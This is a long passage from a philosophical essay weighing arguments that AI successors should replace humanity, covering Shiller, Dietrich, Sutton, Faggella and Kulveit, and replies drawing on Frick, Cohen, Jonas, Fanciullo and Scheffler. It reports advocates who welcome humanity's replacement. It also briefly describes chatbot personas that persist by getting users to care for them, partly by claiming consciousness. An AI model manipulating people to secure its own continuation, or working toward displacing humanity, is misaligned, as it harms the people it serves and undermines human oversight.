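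Someone can also accept all the well-being figures and still not favour the outcome with the highest total. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* argues for our actual descendants spreading across the planets, even if they do so more slowly and with less well-being overall. It compares replacement to a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay argues that this differs from chimpanzees evolving into humans, even if the llamas are delightful. It still supports trying to build a good artificial successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable.

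### Replacing before anyone knows

The table assumes that the successors feel something. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that they do, and that their lives are worth nothing if they don't. The expected value of replacing everyone now (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is then 0.5 × 4,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 2,000, which is still twice what humans would produce.

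Now suppose people can wait to find out whether the machines have experience, but waiting reduces the future's value by 10 per cent. If the machines do have experience, people make way for them and the total is 3,600; if not, people carry on and the total is 900. The expected value of waiting is 0.5 × 3,600 + 0.5 × 900 = 2,250, so waiting is better.

Waiting has an advantage only because we can act on what we learn. If we wait, we can still replace humanity later, but we can't undo an extinction. At even odds that successors have experience, it would be worth giving up as much as 20 per cent of the value to keep that choice. If *p* is the probability that they have experience, replacing now is worth 4,000*p* and waiting is worth 900 + 2,700*p*, so waiting is better if *p* is below about 69 per cent.

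An inconclusive investigation is worth much less. If its answer is wrong equally often in both directions, it has to be right about 86 per cent of the time for waiting to be better than replacing humanity immediately, at even odds. Perhaps 95 per cent of conscious machines would pass a test like ACT, but so would 90 per cent of unconscious ones trained on human writing. Waiting for the results of such a test would be worth only about 1,780, so the calculation would favour replacing humanity immediately.

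Many people will think this reasoning is wrong, since replacing humanity at even odds is a coin toss between a paradise and an empty world. In expected value, the toss is worth the same as a certain 2,000. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome could reasonably prefer to keep the 1,000 that humans would produce, and would wait for much better evidence than 69 per cent.

Keeping a reserve of humans would insure against the possibility that the machines have no experience. Suppose people hand over 99 per cent of the resources now and learn whether the machines have experience after a tenth of the time. If they do, the total is 3,970. If they don't, the humans take everything back and produce about 900. The expected value is about 2,435, which is higher than for either waiting or replacing everyone. But this calculation ignores how long a small population would take to grow again, and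 it assumes that the machines would give the resources back. The reserve keeps the choice open only if the humans in it keep enough power to reverse the handover.

Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that we understand consciousness, meaning and value so poorly that replacing humanity might destroy things we don't yet understand. He adds that individuals and societies could still become much wiser, and that a handover they chose then would be very different from one that competition forced on them. A reader replies that waiting leaves us exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. Those dangers count against waiting, and if they were large enough they could outweigh the reasons for it.

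### Nicer machines

In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, argues for replacing humanity mainly on the ground that humans behave badly. He reports biologists' warnings that we could wipe out up to 20 per cent of living species within thirty years, and concludes that "humans are asteroids". He thinks we are just as bad for one another. He argues that if we could put what is good about humanity, such as art and science, into machines without the cruelty, we should do so and let the machines replace us.

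He thinks education can't solve the problem because evolution is responsible for much of our worst behaviour. He cites research by Wilson and Daly according to which the best predictor of whether someone will abuse or kill a child is whether the child has a stepfather. He compares this with langur monkeys, among whom a new dominant male kills the infants of the previous one. But even if the comparison is right, most stepfathers don't abuse anyone. Murder rates also differ many times over between countries whose people have much the same genes, so laws and upbringing can make a large difference even when a tendency is evolved.

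Dietrich's concern for other species better supports humans leaving without building machines, since machines also need land, metal and energy. He wants the machines because he thinks our art and science are worth preserving. Shiller's stronger thesis implies taking the world away from the animals whose destruction Dietrich holds against us, so the two can agree that humans should go and still disagree about what should happen to other animals.

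Dietrich spends much of the essay on the objection that his machines would be good but dull. Humans had to work their way from explaining thunder by Thor's hammer to explaining it by physics, but the machines would be given a purely scientific view of the world. Nothing would fill them with awe, so they would produce no great art or science and would spend their time being good. Dietrich links this to the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it seems.

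He answers that the machines would discover philosophy. They would be conscious but unable to explain it, and they would be unable to combine their views of the world from inside and from outside. Philosophers still argue with Aristotle's ethics long after his biology became obsolete, and problems that last this long could amaze even a thoroughly scientific mind.

The reply is charming, but it creates a problem for the rest of his plan. Dietrich wants to build our best moral theories into the machines. He also predicts that they won't know whether morality depends on results, as John Stuart Mill thought, or on the nature of the acts themselves, as Immanuel Kant did. We don't know either, so it is unclear which theory the builders should use. The choice matters for the proposal itself, because replacing humanity might be acceptable if only results count but wrong if the nature of the act counts.

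### From "this will happen" to "this is good"

Shiller and Dietrich both give moral reasons for replacement. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, begins with a prediction. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argues that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
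2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks people should feel positive about this. From "the point of view of the universe", he says, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work. We can have intelligent children, for instance, without knowing what intelligence is. Designed minds will understand their own design and be able to change it.

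In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton moves from prediction to approval in one sentence. He suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and concludes that "it should be embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The argument needs a further premise to connect the prediction to the approval, because something can be inevitable without being good. For example, the sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable. People may be wise to accept what they can't prevent, such as growing old, but they don't have to be proud of it.

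One candidate is that later stages of the universe are better than earlier ones. Sutton's list, from dust to design, makes this look plausible because he chose stages that most of us admire. Someone could instead list stars burning out, galaxies drifting apart and everything going cold. Anyone who prefers Sutton's list is judging which developments are good by a standard they already hold, not by the order in which the developments occur.

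The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, looks to physics for the standard. In a passage Kulveit quotes, Verdon writes that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and that people should help this process along. By that standard a forest fire does well, because it captures a lot of energy and produces a lot of entropy. If saying the universe "favours" a future only means that it is likely, that gives us no reason to want it, and if it is bound to happen, it doesn't need our help.

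Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, holds that the only morally compelling answer to his title question is that posthumanity would be better than present humanity, and then questions that answer. If he is right about what would count as a good answer, showing that posthumans are coming does nothing to answer the question.

The prediction is also less secure than Sutton suggests. His four steps depend on what people do, which depends partly on whether they think the outcome is inevitable. Similarly, a bank may fail only because its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money at once. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Ruxandra Teslo describes a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among people who build AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. If that is accurate, part of what seems inevitable is a failure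 to coordinate, which people sometimes overcome.

Sutton is more careful in the interview than in his abstract. He grants that succession could turn out badly, and he wants change to be voluntary. He also says it is up to us whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. Patel answers that kinship isn't reassuring enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand them the future. When Sutton says he is open to change because the present is pretty bad, Patel replies that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind he was agreeing to. Sutton replies that people should work on their own lives and local goals and not insist that the whole future go their way. This is good advice for someone with no influence on the outcome, which makes it odd advice for the people building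 the machines.

In an exchange excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton is asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He says he doesn't think there is anything sacred about human DNA. Perhaps there isn't, but people object to mass murder because of what it does to the victims, and they would object just as strongly if the victims had a different chemistry.

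Sutton's prediction is also in tension with Shiller's thesis. The thesis depends on people controlling what their successors are like, so that those successors live well and lack vices. Sutton thinks succession is inevitable partly because nobody can decide such things. A lack of control may make succession more likely, but it also gives us less reason to expect the successors Shiller describes. Kulveit complains that advocates often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good.

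### A worthy successor

An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society quotes Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcast host, as saying that advanced AI should aim to create a mind so powerful and wise that you "would gladly prefer" it to humanity as the one to determine the future of life. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. His guest in the episode *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* is the astronomer Martin Rees. The title makes stepping aside depend on whether the machines are conscious, which nobody yet knows how to establish.

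Faggella's test improves on the argument from inevitability because a successor could fail it. But it relies on what "you" would gladly prefer. A utilitarian and a Catholic might prefer different successors, and billions of people would prefer none. In his test for a good successor, Christiano at least specifies how large a risk of extinction he would accept instead. Faggella leaves both the threshold and the choice of judge to whoever applies his test.

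In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reports hearing Faggella defend the idea at an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. He described consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that carries it now. He said that AI might carry it much further and create forms of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, and that if so, perhaps we should let it.

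The torch comparison gives us a reason to create conscious machines but no reason to end humanity, because one torch can light another without going out. To argue for replacement, Faggella would also need to claim, as Shiller does, that humans and machines compete for resources. Even then, the sum with 100 units suggests that humans could keep a small share with hardly any loss overall.

It also matters whether the successors are conscious. One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But a library also preserves human writing, and without readers it contains no consciousness. The researcher's reason would apply just as well to the machines of Future E.

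Another guest, a biologist, was excited about merging humans with AI and expected only a select group of people to make the transition. Shiller's proposal forbids such selection against people's wishes. Samuel objects to the whole project. She argues that things are always valuable *to someone*, never from a cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us". Street would broadly agree with her about value, but a believer in stance-independent value would not. Samuel still thinks humans will keep changing, as they always have, and that humanism needs to say which changes to welcome instead of defending a fixed list of human traits.

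### Why the view spreads

Kulveit calls the view that AI should replace humanity *successionism*, and he tries to explain its appeal without asking whether it is true. He treats ideas as things that spread if they benefit the people who hold them, for example by relieving *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

In his account, people who build AI feel plenty of this tension. Most of them know the arguments that their work might be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines could make human achievements irrelevant, and they dread a catastrophe. They want to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned that technical progress usually makes life better. Successionism relieves all these tensions, because if machines are our rightful heirs, then the people building them are heroes on the winning side of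 history, and the future will be good.

Kulveit thinks such a view forms from ideas already circulating in the culture. Some make humans seem less worth saving, for example by dwelling on their cruelty or the damage they have done to the environment. Others raise the machines' standing by calling them our children or comparing their critics to racists. Still others present humanity's replacement as destiny. He expects the pressure to adopt the view to be greatest on people who work closest to the technology.

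This story is plausible, but Kulveit gives no measurements to support it. One reader doubts that most successionists ever felt the sadness and fear it describes, and suggests they just assume progress is good and never think seriously about the drawbacks. Kulveit notes that people also relieve the same tension in other ways, for instance by telling themselves it is better if the good guys build the technology first.

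Even a correct account of why people hold a view doesn't show that the view is false. A man's need for money may lead him to believe that his lottery ticket has won, but we have to check the numbers to find out whether it has. Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he gives his reasons in an appendix. Another reader points out that someone could write almost the same essay about AI safety. People who worry about AI can also see themselves as heroes who understand what others miss, but that doesn't make their worries unfounded.

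How people came to hold a belief can still affect how much we should trust their opinions. If builders would come to believe in a worthy successor whether or not one was possible, then the belief of many builders is poor evidence that one is possible. But that gives us no reason to ignore Shiller's argument, because we can examine his premises ourselves, whatever led him to write them.

Kulveit adds that AI systems can now also spread these ideas. Without moderation, the chatbot characters that persist are the ones that get people to look after them, and claiming to be conscious helps them do that. Meanwhile, companies often instruct their systems to deny being conscious and to seem content with serving people. So an AI system's opinion on whether it should replace us is weak evidence, just like its reports about its own feelings.

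## Whether humanity is valuable for its own sake

Shiller found it hard to see what value humanity could have that no successor could replace. Frick (2017) proposes one in *On the survival of humanity*. He thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and whole cultures are, and that anyone who responds properly to this value will want humanity to survive. He first argues against a more familiar reason for wanting this, that more happy people would get to live.

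### Adding happy lives

Frick rejects the argument that we have reason to prevent extinction because more happy people will live if humanity lasts longer, every happy life makes the world better, and we have reason to make the world better. Even if it succeeded, this argument would give us no reason to prefer humans to successors, since a happy machine would add a happy life too.

Frick argues against the claim that every happy life makes the world better. If a couple decide against a third child, few people think they have made the world worse, even if the child would have been happy. The philosopher John Broome calls this the *intuition of neutrality*, the idea that adding a person whose well-being would fall within a wide range makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome himself thinks we have to give it up.

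The intuition that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse is hard to state consistently. Suppose one person exists and has a well-being of 5. We could add a second person with a well-being of 3, or a different second person with a well-being of 5. If adding someone always left the world exactly as good as before, these two additions would be equally good. But the second is better, because the newcomer is better off. Frick therefore understands neutrality as *parity*. Two things are on a par when we can compare them, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. In his view, well-being has value on condition that somebody exists to have it. Similarly, we have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just to keep them.

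Broome objects that neutral additions are "greedy", because they can cancel out real losses. Suppose one person has a well-being of 6, and we add a second person at 1, which we count as neutral. Moving both to 4 is then an improvement, since the total rises from 7 to 8 and is shared equally. So the final world can't be worse than the original. If it were, the world with 6 and 1 would be worse than the original too, and the addition would not have been neutral. Yet the first person has lost a third of her well-being, and the only thing offsetting her loss is an addition that was supposed to be neutral.

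Frick replies that believing in neutrality doesn't commit someone to the view that a neutral addition must never offset a loss. This makes his position consistent, but many people will still think that the first person's loss made things worse. To undermine the argument he rejects, Frick needs only the modest claim that adding happy lives is neutral in many cases.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to Frick on behalf of the people who would never live. They discuss the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's restriction that only individuals' reasons can count for or against a moral principle. The value of future lives then has to rest on an interest of the people who would live them, and it is hard to say whose interest we neglect if those people never exist. But even if Beard and Kaczmarek can solve this problem, possible machines could have the same kind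 of interest in living, so a defence of survival based on happy lives would not show that humanity is special.

### Cherishing a thing

Frick's argument has two premises: that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that responding properly to a thing's final value includes being disposed to preserve it. He asks readers to grant the first premise and, in a footnote, refers them to defences of the value of species, such as Holmes Rolston's. He does explain what he finds special about humanity, including its capacities for language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. But the argument offers little to persuade someone who denies that these give humanity final value.

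The second premise is not true of everything that has final value. Someone who loves a concert doesn't want it to last for ever. Korsgaard made this point to Frick, who suggests that we *savour* passing things such as concerts but *cherish* things that can last a long time if we look after them, such as people, languages and species. He puts humanity in the second group. A sceptic might reply that human history is more like a novel, which can be better for having an ending. But even a reader who wants a novel to end doesn't want the last half torn out, and if humanity could last for millions of years, extinction in the next few centuries would come very early in that history.

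The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar attitude in *A Truth in Conservatism* (2004), which Frick cites. Cohen was a socialist, and by conservatism he meant a wish to keep valuable things that already exist. He contrasted cherishing a thing with valuing it only until something better comes along. A man who would swap his grandmother's kitchen table for any slightly better one values good tables, but he doesn't cherish that table. Cohen thought we have reason to cherish particular valuable things, and so to keep them even when we could replace them with things of somewhat greater value. He accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason.

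If Cohen is right, Shiller can't justify replacing humanity merely by showing that his successors would be better. Someone who gives up humanity as soon as a better alternative appears treats it as the man treats his table. But Shiller promises an enormous improvement, and we can't tell from Cohen's principle how large an improvement has to be before we should accept the loss.

### Rhinoceroses and forests

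In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman questioned whether a species' value gives us a reason to make it last longer. Even if it is good for the world to contain white rhinoceroses, it doesn't follow that the world would be better with twice as many at once, so it is unclear why it would be better with twice as many generations. If we have no reason to want more human beings now, perhaps we have no reason to want more later.

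Frick replies that cherishing, protecting and respecting something are all ways of responding to its final value, and that none of them commits us to wanting more instances of it. We can therefore want humanity to last without wanting a larger population.

Finneron-Burns objects in *'Humanity'* that this reply conflates humans with humanity. There can be only one humanity, because even groups living on different planets would together make up one humanity. Frick's remark about "instances" therefore makes sense only if it is about individual humans. But if we can respond properly to the value of humans without creating more of them, we can do so while letting them die out. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this conclusion.

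She argues that humanity is more like a forest than like the Great Sphinx of Giza, because humans die. We can preserve the Sphinx without building more sphinxes. Preserving a forest doesn't require planting other forests, but it does require planting new trees in that one.

The comparison shows that Frick expressed himself loosely, but it also suggests how to repair his reply. A forester who plants a sapling whenever an old oak falls doesn't have to want twice as many oaks. Frick can likewise say that the species has final value and that it needs new members to continue. This answers Lenman because it gives us a reason to want later generations but not a larger population now.

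The repaired reply treats new people partly as a means of keeping humanity going, and a person might object to having been born for the sake of the species. Finneron-Burns also points out that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans. For example, people might have to accept much poorer lives to prevent a change in the climate that would end the species. She isn't sure whether humanity's value could outweigh their suffering.

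If a machine replaced each person who died, there would still be a civilisation, but eventually there would be no humans. Whether this preserved what mattered would depend on why humanity was worth preserving.

### Capacities or history

Frick's list mostly covers things humans can do, and the machines of Future C may be able to do all of them. If humanity is instead valuable because it is this particular thing with this particular past, no machine could have the same value. But that value would then be final without being intrinsic, like the value of the widow's wedding ring.

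The table shows what would become of humanity's value in Futures C and D on four views of where it comes from.

| Source of the value | Future C | Future D |
|---|---|---|
| Reason alone | Continues | Continues |
| Everything on Frick's list | Continues if the machines understand and care about the culture they carry on | Mostly ends, unless the machines also respond to moral reasons and make art |
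| A shared cultural history | Continues | Ends, or nearly so |
| Unbroken biological descent | Ends | Ends |

The first view is the most generous to machines, but it may not give us a reason to prevent extinction. In an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton considers the proposal that we should postpone extinction so that rational activity continues. He argues that it faces objections similar to those against the utilitarian argument from happy lives, but more robust. Critics of that argument say that we have reason to make existing people happy but not to create happy people. Clifton adds that we also have reason to help existing people become rational, but not to create rational people. For example, someone who values reason has grounds for teaching a child to think, but it is much less clear that they have grounds for having a child.

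The last view has the opposite problem, because unbroken descent is extremely common. Every bacterium alive today has a line of ancestors as long as ours. If our line matters more than theirs, it must be because of what happened in it, such as people learning to speak, burying their dead and abolishing slavery. These events matter largely because of the capacities people showed in them. So anyone who bases humanity's value on its history has to explain why that history is valuable, and will probably mention many of the things on Frick's list.

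Jonathan Knutzen develops the historical view in *Unfinished Business* (2023). He borrows the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that extinction any time soon would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. According to Masny's *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (2025), Knutzen argues that some further cultural developments would make our history more "collectively meaningful", and that premature extinction would rule them out. Masny objects that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life, our reasons for preventing extinction differ substantially from the ones Knutzen gives.

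One person can sometimes finish what another started. Franz Xaver Süssmayr completed the Requiem that Mozart left unfinished at his death, and choirs still perform it. The machines of Future C could do the same for human science, if what mattered was that the work got done. But a woman who has spent years trying to make peace with her brother doesn't want a stranger to do it for her after she dies. Some of humanity's unfinished business, such as learning to live without war, may be like that, because the machines could live in peace for a million years without our ever having managed it.

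We can also combine the two sources of value. A friend's wit may make her worth loving, but a wittier stranger would not replace her, because you love *her* and not just her wit. Similarly, humanity's capacities could make it worth cherishing, and so give us reason to preserve humanity itself and not just the capacities. On this view, Future C involves a real loss even though the machines are as valuable as we were. This is probably the best version of Frick's position, because it keeps his list and still explains why a successor with everything on it would not make up for our absence.

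However, the machines would then have the same kind of claim to be preserved. Suppose that a thousand years into Future C, someone proposes dismantling the machines to make room for newly created humans. Anyone who shares Cohen's attitude has a reason to object, because the machines are now the valuable thing that already exists. Humanity would be irreplaceable on this view, but so would its successors, white rhinoceroses and the Welsh language. Our reason to preserve humanity would therefore not depend on humans being worth more than anyone else.

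In Future D the loss would be greater, because little of our culture would continue either. But this would not show that D's machines lacked value of their own, or that anyone would be entitled to destroy them. The machines might have capacities that no human could recognise but that are as impressive as those on Frick's list.

### Jonas's imperative

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas tried to argue for something close to the premise Frick asks his readers to grant. Like Anders, he thought modern technology had changed what ethics needs to cover. Earlier moralists could assume that there would be people in the future. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thought that individuals may risk their own lives but that nobody may risk the existence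 of humanity.

A "genuine" human life requires more than survival. The inhabitants of Bernal's zoo are biologically human and may live pleasantly, but they have no responsibility for their world. If that responsibility is part of a genuine human life, Future B could violate the imperative even though nobody dies.

Jonas based his imperative on living nature rather than on a right to be born, since people who don't exist can't claim one. Every organism acts to stay alive and so affirms its own existence, and Jonas held that a world with purposes is better than one without. In human beings, purpose has developed into the capacity for responsibility. He concluded that our first responsibility is to ensure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist. He also admitted that, without religion, the duty to preserve humanity would be hard to justify.

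Critics object that Jonas moves from what is the case to what ought to be, since the fact that organisms try to stay alive doesn't show that it is good for them to succeed. As Street would point out, creatures that try to survive will outnumber creatures that don't, whether or not survival has any value. Jonas's best answer was that anyone who looks at a helpless newborn can see that someone ought to care for it, so at least one fact brings an obligation with it. But the newborn already exists and will suffer if neglected, whereas people who stop having children leave no baby uncared for.

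Jonas also faces the choice between capacities and history. If the capacity for responsibility is what must be preserved, machines that took responsibility could preserve it. Jonas would have disagreed, because he thought that only organisms, which have to keep renewing themselves to exist, have purposes of their own. It is plausible that a thermostat has no purposes of its own, since it loses nothing when somebody switches it off. But the machines of Future C have experience, and they might care a great deal about continuing to exist.

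### How much the reason weighs

Jonas's imperative does not allow us to trade humanity for successors, however much better off they would be. Frick is more cautious. In a note to *On the survival of humanity*, he says he takes no stand on how weighty our reasons to preserve humanity are or on exactly what they are reasons to do. This leaves a large gap because, as Mogensen observes, someone who is confident that humanity's survival is good may still not know how much priority to give to preventing extinction.

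The example with 100 units of resources gives a rough idea of how much the weight matters. The totals were 1,000 for ordinary humans, 4,000 for successors and 3,970 for successors with a small human reserve. Suppose humanity's continued existence adds a further value *V*. Keeping everything for humans is better than complete replacement only if *V* is greater than 3,000, or three times the total well-being of all the humans. Keeping the small reserve is better than complete replacement if *V* is greater than 30, which is the well-being of three people.

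Even a fairly weak reason to preserve humanity would count against extinction, but only an extremely strong one would justify denying the successors most of the resources. This fits Frick's reply to Lenman. If the final value of humanity doesn't require a larger population, a secure and flourishing community might be enough to respect it. Frick and Cohen might object to adding the value of a cherished thing to a sum of well-being. But they accept that other considerations can outweigh the reason to preserve it, so they also need some way to compare that reason with those considerations.

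### Fanciullo's challenge

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that nobody has a principled way to make this comparison. He is criticising *additional value views*, which hold that humanity's survival has value beyond the well-being of the people in it. He counts Frick's and Samuel Scheffler's views among them. Scheffler thinks the value of humanity gives us reasons to extend the chain of generations. The rival *welfare aggregation view* counts only the number and quality of future lives.

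Fanciullo starts with a future in which everyone is miserable and nothing will ever improve. Extinction seems better, so humanity's additional value can't outweigh every amount of suffering. He expects defenders of additional value to prefer extinction even if all future lives fall just short of being worth living. But if all future lives are barely worth living, survival seems better. We can get from this future to the previous one by changing one life at a time, so at some point changing a single life must stop survival from being better than extinction.

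Suppose there will be 1,000 future people, each with a well-being of either 1 or −1. If *b* of them have bad lives, their total well-being is 1,000 − 2*b*. On the welfare aggregation view, survival is better than extinction as long as fewer than 500 people have bad lives. If humanity's existence adds a value of 100, that limit rises to 550. Fanciullo asks what could justify putting the limit there and not at 540 or 600.

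Defenders of additional value could say that survival stops being better as soon as total well-being becomes negative. Fanciullo replies that the additional value would then make a difference only when good and bad lives balanced exactly, so it would hardly be worth positing. Defenders could also say that some of these futures are *imprecisely equal* to extinction, a relation much like the parity that Frick uses. In Parfit's example, perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more good paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater. But some future on the scale would still have to be the first that was worse than extinction rather than imprecisely equal to it, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to identify it.

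He concedes that additional value views may still be true, since there could be a fact about where the limit lies even if we can't discover it. But he thinks our inability to find it should make us suspicious of these views, especially when the rival view gives a clear answer in every case.

The same difficulty arises whenever we care about more than one thing. A city's residents may think that an old cathedral is worth repairing for its own sake but not worth a thousand lives, and nobody can say exactly how many injuries to builders would make the repairs wrong. That doesn't show that the cathedral has no value of its own. This problem doesn't arise on the welfare aggregation view, which includes only one kind of value, but that view has other problems. Clifton notes that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, for instance if it had enough people.

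Fanciullo compares survival only with extinction, which makes the additional value look less important than it might be. Suppose humanity's existence has a large additional value, but only while its total well-being is positive. If the alternative is an empty world, positive well-being already makes survival better, so the additional value doesn't change the verdict. But it could change the verdict if the alternative is Future C, because the machines might have slightly more well-being than humans would have had.

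Fanciullo has since become more sympathetic to such views. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he distinguishes *outright* value views from *conditional* ones and argues that the recent objections are problems for outright views, but that many conditional views avoid them entirely. He adds that conditional views have their own drawbacks and still face a challenge.

Whether successors should replace humanity depends heavily on how humanity's additional value is tied to its members' well-being. If humanity has a fixed additional value as long as its members live well, then in the example with 100 units, this can justify keeping a small human reserve and leaving the rest to the successors. If the additional value instead grows in proportion to human well-being, so that each unit of human well-being counts *m* times, a unit of resources produces a value of 10*m* if humans use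 it and 40 if successors do. The successors should then get everything if *m* is less than 4, and the humans should if it is more than 4. Two people could therefore agree that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that this value depends on people living well, but disagree about whether to share the world with successors.

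## Reasons that hold from the human point of view

Even if humanity matters only because humans care about it, humans are the ones who will decide whether to build successors or make way for them, and they can act on reasons that wouldn't move an impartial outsider.

### A world that ends after your death

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after our deaths.

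Few people would be indifferent to this news just because they won't be alive to see it, and few would try to work out whether the end of all love and music outweighs the end of all torture. Scheffler concludes that we care about more than our own experiences and getting the best overall result. We also want the particular things we value to last, which is close to the attitude Cohen defended.

Many projects would also lose their point. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only until the asteroid struck. Researchers happily work towards cures they don't expect to live to see, but that work would be pointless if no one else survived to benefit.

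Grief could explain much of this reaction, since the asteroid would kill everyone we love. Scheffler removes that explanation with a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but the people now alive will be the last. In the novel they sink into deep apathy, but Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this the *afterlife conjecture*.

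Everyone now alive will die, and Scheffler points out that we don't treat this as a catastrophe, though we would if no new people were going to be born, which is the only difference in the infertile world. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. Self-interest may explain part of the reaction, because the youngest people would have nobody to look after them in old age. But Scheffler doesn't believe that people would face the end of humanity calmly if robots could nurse them.

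Some things would matter just as much in an infertile world. People would still want relief from severe pain, and they would probably still value their friends. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly board is already pointless in the relevant sense, so the coming end of humanity wouldn't make it pointless.

Scheffler thinks that the value of many activities depends on there being future people, not just on our believing there will be. Suppose a drug could make people in the infertile world believe that children were being born again. They might go back to work with enthusiasm, but before taking it most of us would say that the drug was a poor substitute for the children. This shows what we assume about value, and Scheffler admits that the assumption could be false. A historian in that world who gave up his research on Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, or he might have discovered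 how much the value of his work depended on its place in a continuing human history.

### Johnston's criticism

Mark Johnston, reviewing the published lectures in Boston Review, objects that something can be necessary for everything we value without mattering more than those things. Nothing we care about would exist without the Big Bang, but nobody cares more about the Big Bang than about their children. Scheffler had anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that humanity's survival, unlike a mineral in our diet, matters to us in its own right, and that its end would strike us as a *reason* to care less about other things. This shows that future people are more than a background condition, but not that they matter more to us than the people we love.

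Johnston has another explanation for our calm about ordinary death. When we love people, we know from the start that they will die, but we don't think of the human species as having a familiar lifespan. Its end would therefore shock us in a way that a grandmother's death at ninety does not. Scheffler considers a similar explanation based on disappointed expectations. He doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be any more confident that their activities were worthwhile, but he can only guess.

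A fairer comparison would make both losses equally vivid. Johnston imagines that everyone you care about is in a prison that somebody will bomb in an hour. You can save them, but if you do, a device will destroy humanity after they have all died natural deaths. To even up the numbers, he then supposes that the people you care about make up half of humanity, and that the other half will get a few more generations only if the people you care about are destroyed. He doesn't know what he would choose, and he suspects that people would predict their own choices too flatteringly.

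Johnston's most serious objection is that if Scheffler is right that we need humanity to have a future, we also need that future to be worthwhile. A future of Mafia families fighting across the galaxy, or of people who did nothing but take part in reality shows, would be at least as demoralising as extinction. This matters for Future B, because a novelist may take little comfort from having human descendants if the machines keep them so well entertained that they never read.

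But suppose a life can be worthwhile only if worthwhile lives come after it. Humanity will end one day, so the last generation won't meet this condition. Then the generation before it won't either, and so on back to the first humans, which means no human life would ever have been worthwhile. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's returns come from the next investor's money.

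This happens only if a life's value depends *entirely* on what follows. Suppose instead that each generation's lives have 4 units of value whatever happens later, plus 0.6 of a unit for every unit the next generation has. The last generation then has 4 units, the one before it has 6.4, and the one before that has 7.84. In general, a generation *k* generations before the last has 10 − 6 × 0.6^*k*, which is already 9.96 when *k* is 10. The numbers are invented, but in a pattern like this an approaching end could devastate the last few generations and hardly affect earlier ones, which fits the way most people feel about the death of the sun.

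The same calculation limits what Scheffler's cases can justify. Johnston notes that if I need future people only to keep my own projects worthwhile, a few generations after my death may be enough. I would then have little reason of this kind to care about a climate disaster five hundred years from now. To explain why the distant future matters, we would need another reason, such as concern for the people who will live then.

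Johnston's own answer to the Ponzi problem is that many goods don't depend on the future, including food, dancing, conversation, lovemaking and helping people in distress. He is surely right, but this doesn't refute Scheffler's more modest claim, because cancer research and most politics do depend on it. A seismologist in the infertile world might give up her work on safer buildings and take up the cello. Her life might then be as good as it would have been, but she could still reasonably lament that nobody would come after her.

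### An infertile world with machine successors

Suppose the last humans know that the machines of Future C will follow them. In a note, Scheffler discusses a similar case, in which a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appears as humans die out. He thinks they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts that their arrival would seem as good as our survival. One reason is that we like to feel at home in the future. Scheffler compares a future with people we care about to a party we had to leave early, and a future without them to a gathering of strangers.

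But machines that humans had built and taught might not be strangers. Some might remember particular people and miss them. Scheffler's doubt therefore applies more strongly to a species that appears from nowhere than to the machines of Future C.

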